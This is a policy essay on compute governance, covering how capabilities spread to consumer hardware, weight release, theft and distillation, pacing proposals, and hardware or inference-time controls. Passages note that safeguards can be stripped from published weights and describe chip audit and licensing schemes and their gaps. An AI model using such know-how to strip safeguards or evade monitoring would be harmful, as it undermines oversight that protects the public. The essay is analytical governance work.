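If compute gets steadily more efficient, a compute limit set today will eventually cover nothing important. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that large developers will still be worth watching. They describe an access effect, which makes any given capability cheaper so that more people can reach it, and a performance effect, which lets everyone, including the developers who spend the most, get a better model for the same money. A developer with a large budget therefore reaches a new capability first, and has a better model by the time a smaller developer catches up.

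A rough calculation shows the size of these effects. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year, or five times as efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 training operations today:

| Who trains the model | Operations available | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 10^26 | None |
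| Smaller company | 10^25 | 17 months |
| Owner of 16 H100s, running for a year | 5 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| Owner of one RTX 4090, running for a year | 2.6 × 10^21 | 6.6 years |

After 3.3 years, when the owner of 16 H100s catches up, the leading developer would get 200 times as much from the same budget. Frontier budgets are also growing, which widens the gap.

Closed frontier models have come first on average, as predicted, but models that fit on a gaming card trail the frontier by 5 to 14 months rather than six years. The access effect is much faster when companies with large budgets train models and release the weights, because users then do not have to train their own. Puri finds the same pattern in benchmark scores for over 5,000 open models, where the model size needed for one middling score fell about tenfold in a year.

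One weakness of the argument is that a leading developer can fail to notice a dangerous capability in its own model, which the lags don't measure. Ansari's paper on inference points out that much of what a model can do depends on the tools and software around it, which outsiders often build after release. If the weights are public by then, people discover the capability at about the same time as it spreads. Testing models with the best available tools before release would reduce this risk.

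### How weights reach private devices

A person can run a capable model at home only if its developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or another company copies much of the model's ability through distillation and publishes the result.

**Release** is by far the most common route and can't be undone. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power, and the developer can't monitor what people do with their copies. In 2025 Ball judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change. If every company stopped releasing weights tomorrow, people would keep the models they have, but those models would fall further behind each month.

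**Theft** of model weights is less useful to someone with a home machine, because the closed frontier models are probably too big to run on it. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion weights per token and, as mixture-of-experts models, have eight times as many in total, or 3.6 trillion. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 1.8 TB, which would fill 19 Mac Studios with 96 GB each, at a total cost of over $100,000. A government or a rival company could easily afford this, and could then train smaller models on the stolen model's output.

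Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Stopping a state would take the highest levels. Limits on training compute do little about model theft, because the thief doesn't need to train anything.

Distillation became a major political dispute in 2026. In a report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. The committees' chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked.

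The committees had trouble tracking who uses Chinese models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they gave Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor, as examples of companies that do. The three companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, and briefed the committees on how they used them. People who run models on their own computers give no such briefings, so any figure for home use would be much less certain.

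The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models as of October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations, over the distillation claims. The response so far combines limits on government purchases, technical defenses by AI companies and support for American alternatives. Anthropic, for example, reported industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude and now stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that reveal the model's reasoning.

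Such defenses can slow distillation but probably can't stop it, since a company that sells answers has to let customers see them. Developers can also improve their models with reinforcement learning, without a stronger teacher model, so it is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to any one model.

US government support for American open models would increase what people can run at home. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote these models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. If it succeeds, fewer Americans will run Chinese models, but the models they run instead will be just as hard to withdraw once downloaded. The bill may therefore ease concerns about foreign influence, but it would do little about the risks of any capable model in private hands.

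### Buying time

Supporters of compute governance mostly accept that it can't keep a capability from the public permanently. They want to use the time between the first data center model with a dangerous ability and the first home model with it. Ball describes the frontier as a preview that lets a government see what many more people, including criminals, will soon have. In that time, a government can warn the owners of vulnerable systems, improve defenses and decide whether the next set of weights should be public.

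Slowing the leading AI developers could also slow those who copy them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies developed weaker models for a while, Chinese companies would have less to distill and steal. The same reasoning applies to local models, many of which are trained using larger ones. This reasoning is weaker for developers that improve their models by other means, and a slowdown in one country could let others take the lead. Parrack argues that the US can take that risk because its main advantage is computing power rather than a few months' lead in research.

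*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has the most specific plan. Companies would publish how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. They could use at most a fixed share for research aimed at making AI more capable, and the rest would go to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent the worst outcomes, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

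Home models trail data center models by between 4 and 14 months. That is enough time to fix known software flaws or train staff, but not to pass most laws or replace much hardware. The delay is longer for very long tasks than for single questions, and long tasks are where it matters most. Each new capability has its own delay, so defenders get time to prepare for each one.

Even after a model spreads, access to data centers still limits how many copies of it anyone can run. A company with a large data center can run many thousands at once, while a home machine struggles to run one. Harm that requires a huge number of copies would still require a large data center or many hijacked devices, but harm that requires only one good answer from the model would not.

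Critics of compute governance see problems that extra time can't fix. Ansari's paper on inference summarizes Alexander's argument that capable, efficient open models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, because people no longer have to use those companies. Hooker objects that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable. These are strong objections to a permanent compute threshold and to attempts to control what people run at home, but weaker objections to rules for the largest developers, because the evidence still shows new capabilities appearing there first.

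### Rules for running models, for chips and for uses

If training thresholds miss too much, a government could regulate the running of models instead. Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor what users do, verify which model a company is running, or block some requests. Commercial products already exist for 15 of them, including identity checks on large customers, like the checks banks have long done on their own customers.

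These controls depend on a company operating the model for its user. Ansari's ratings cover only large commercial providers and exclude home use as outside their reach. On a private device, one person can be the provider, the user and the one who modifies the model, so no separate party can keep records or refuse a request. Other companies can still apply some limited controls. A site that hosts weights could check them before listing them, and a bank or email service could block an AI agent that behaves suspiciously, wherever it runs.

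Another option is to build controls into the chips. Ansari's paper on hardware describes one design with thousands of security blocks, each tracking its own usage allowance and controlling a part of the chip's essential logic. The allowance shrinks as the chip works, and when it runs out the block needs a new license. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. A second design puts a separate guard processor and the AI chip in one tamper-proof case. A third adapts the counters that H100s already have for finding software problems, but it would be the easiest to tamper with.

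According to the research Ansari reviews, no one has built a working prototype of a chip feature for governance. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and enough chips would have the feature 4 years after that. If chipmakers started in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and 2035. By then, several more generations of phones and laptops without the feature will be in use.

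A regulator would also learn very little about a home machine by counting its operations. Writing a 20,000-token answer with Ergo takes about 2.2 × 10^15 operations, which an RTX 4090 could do in less than 30 seconds if its memory kept up. A game can keep the same card busy all evening, so the count would hardly distinguish running a model from playing a game. Training a frontier model takes billions of times more operations than writing that answer, so counting operations could still work well in a data center.

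Rules on how people use AI apply wherever the model runs, since fraud is illegal whether the criminal used a laptop or a cloud service. But authorities can usually enforce them only after someone has done harm, and an anonymous offender may be hard to find. Ball thinks such rules can easily burden honest users and are not enough on their own. He would regulate frontier AI companies, rather than individual models, through government-authorized private bodies. A company that joined one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models.

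Ball's approach would suit closed models better than open ones, because one of the safeguards he lists is monitoring for illegal requests, which a company usually can't do once it has published its weights. The certifying body could still examine the company's tests and its decision to publish.

### Privacy and control of consumer chips

A chatbot company can store what its customers type, hand it over under a court order, or withdraw the model they rely on. It can do none of this to someone who runs a model on a laptop with no network connection. That matters to a patient with an embarrassing symptom, a lawyer with a client's files, someone whose government punishes people for asking the wrong questions, and anyone who wants a tool that nobody else can change or switch off.

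Monitoring how people use models would affect privacy much more than monitoring training. A training run involves a company and its chips, while a record of someone's questions can reveal their health, politics and plans. Auditors can check data centers without reading any content. In a method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. Nobody has an equally discreet way to check what a person asks a model at home.

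The same privacy protects people who mean harm, because no provider can notice what they are doing and close their account. Puri's simulations suggest that small open models on consumer hardware could already support nearly all of the digital misuse campaigns in the study.

Puri argues against simply lowering the compute limits to catch misuse. The ordinary work in the study, such as predicting protein shapes, transcribing customer calls and filtering spam, took more computing power than the misuse did, so a limit low enough to stop the misuse would stop much of the legitimate work first. Home users would be in the same position, since they use the same chip to run models, play games, edit video and do schoolwork.

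Enforcement would be harder still. Even if new chips needed a license, hundreds of millions of older ones would keep working, and people could resell them. Finding unlicensed use would mean inspecting private computers or requiring them to transmit records of their use. That would give a government far more power over its citizens than an audit of a dozen companies does, and the information would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

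For now, the memory shortage does more than any of these laws to keep the largest open models off home machines. The shortage will probably end before the chip industry could put a license check into most new devices.
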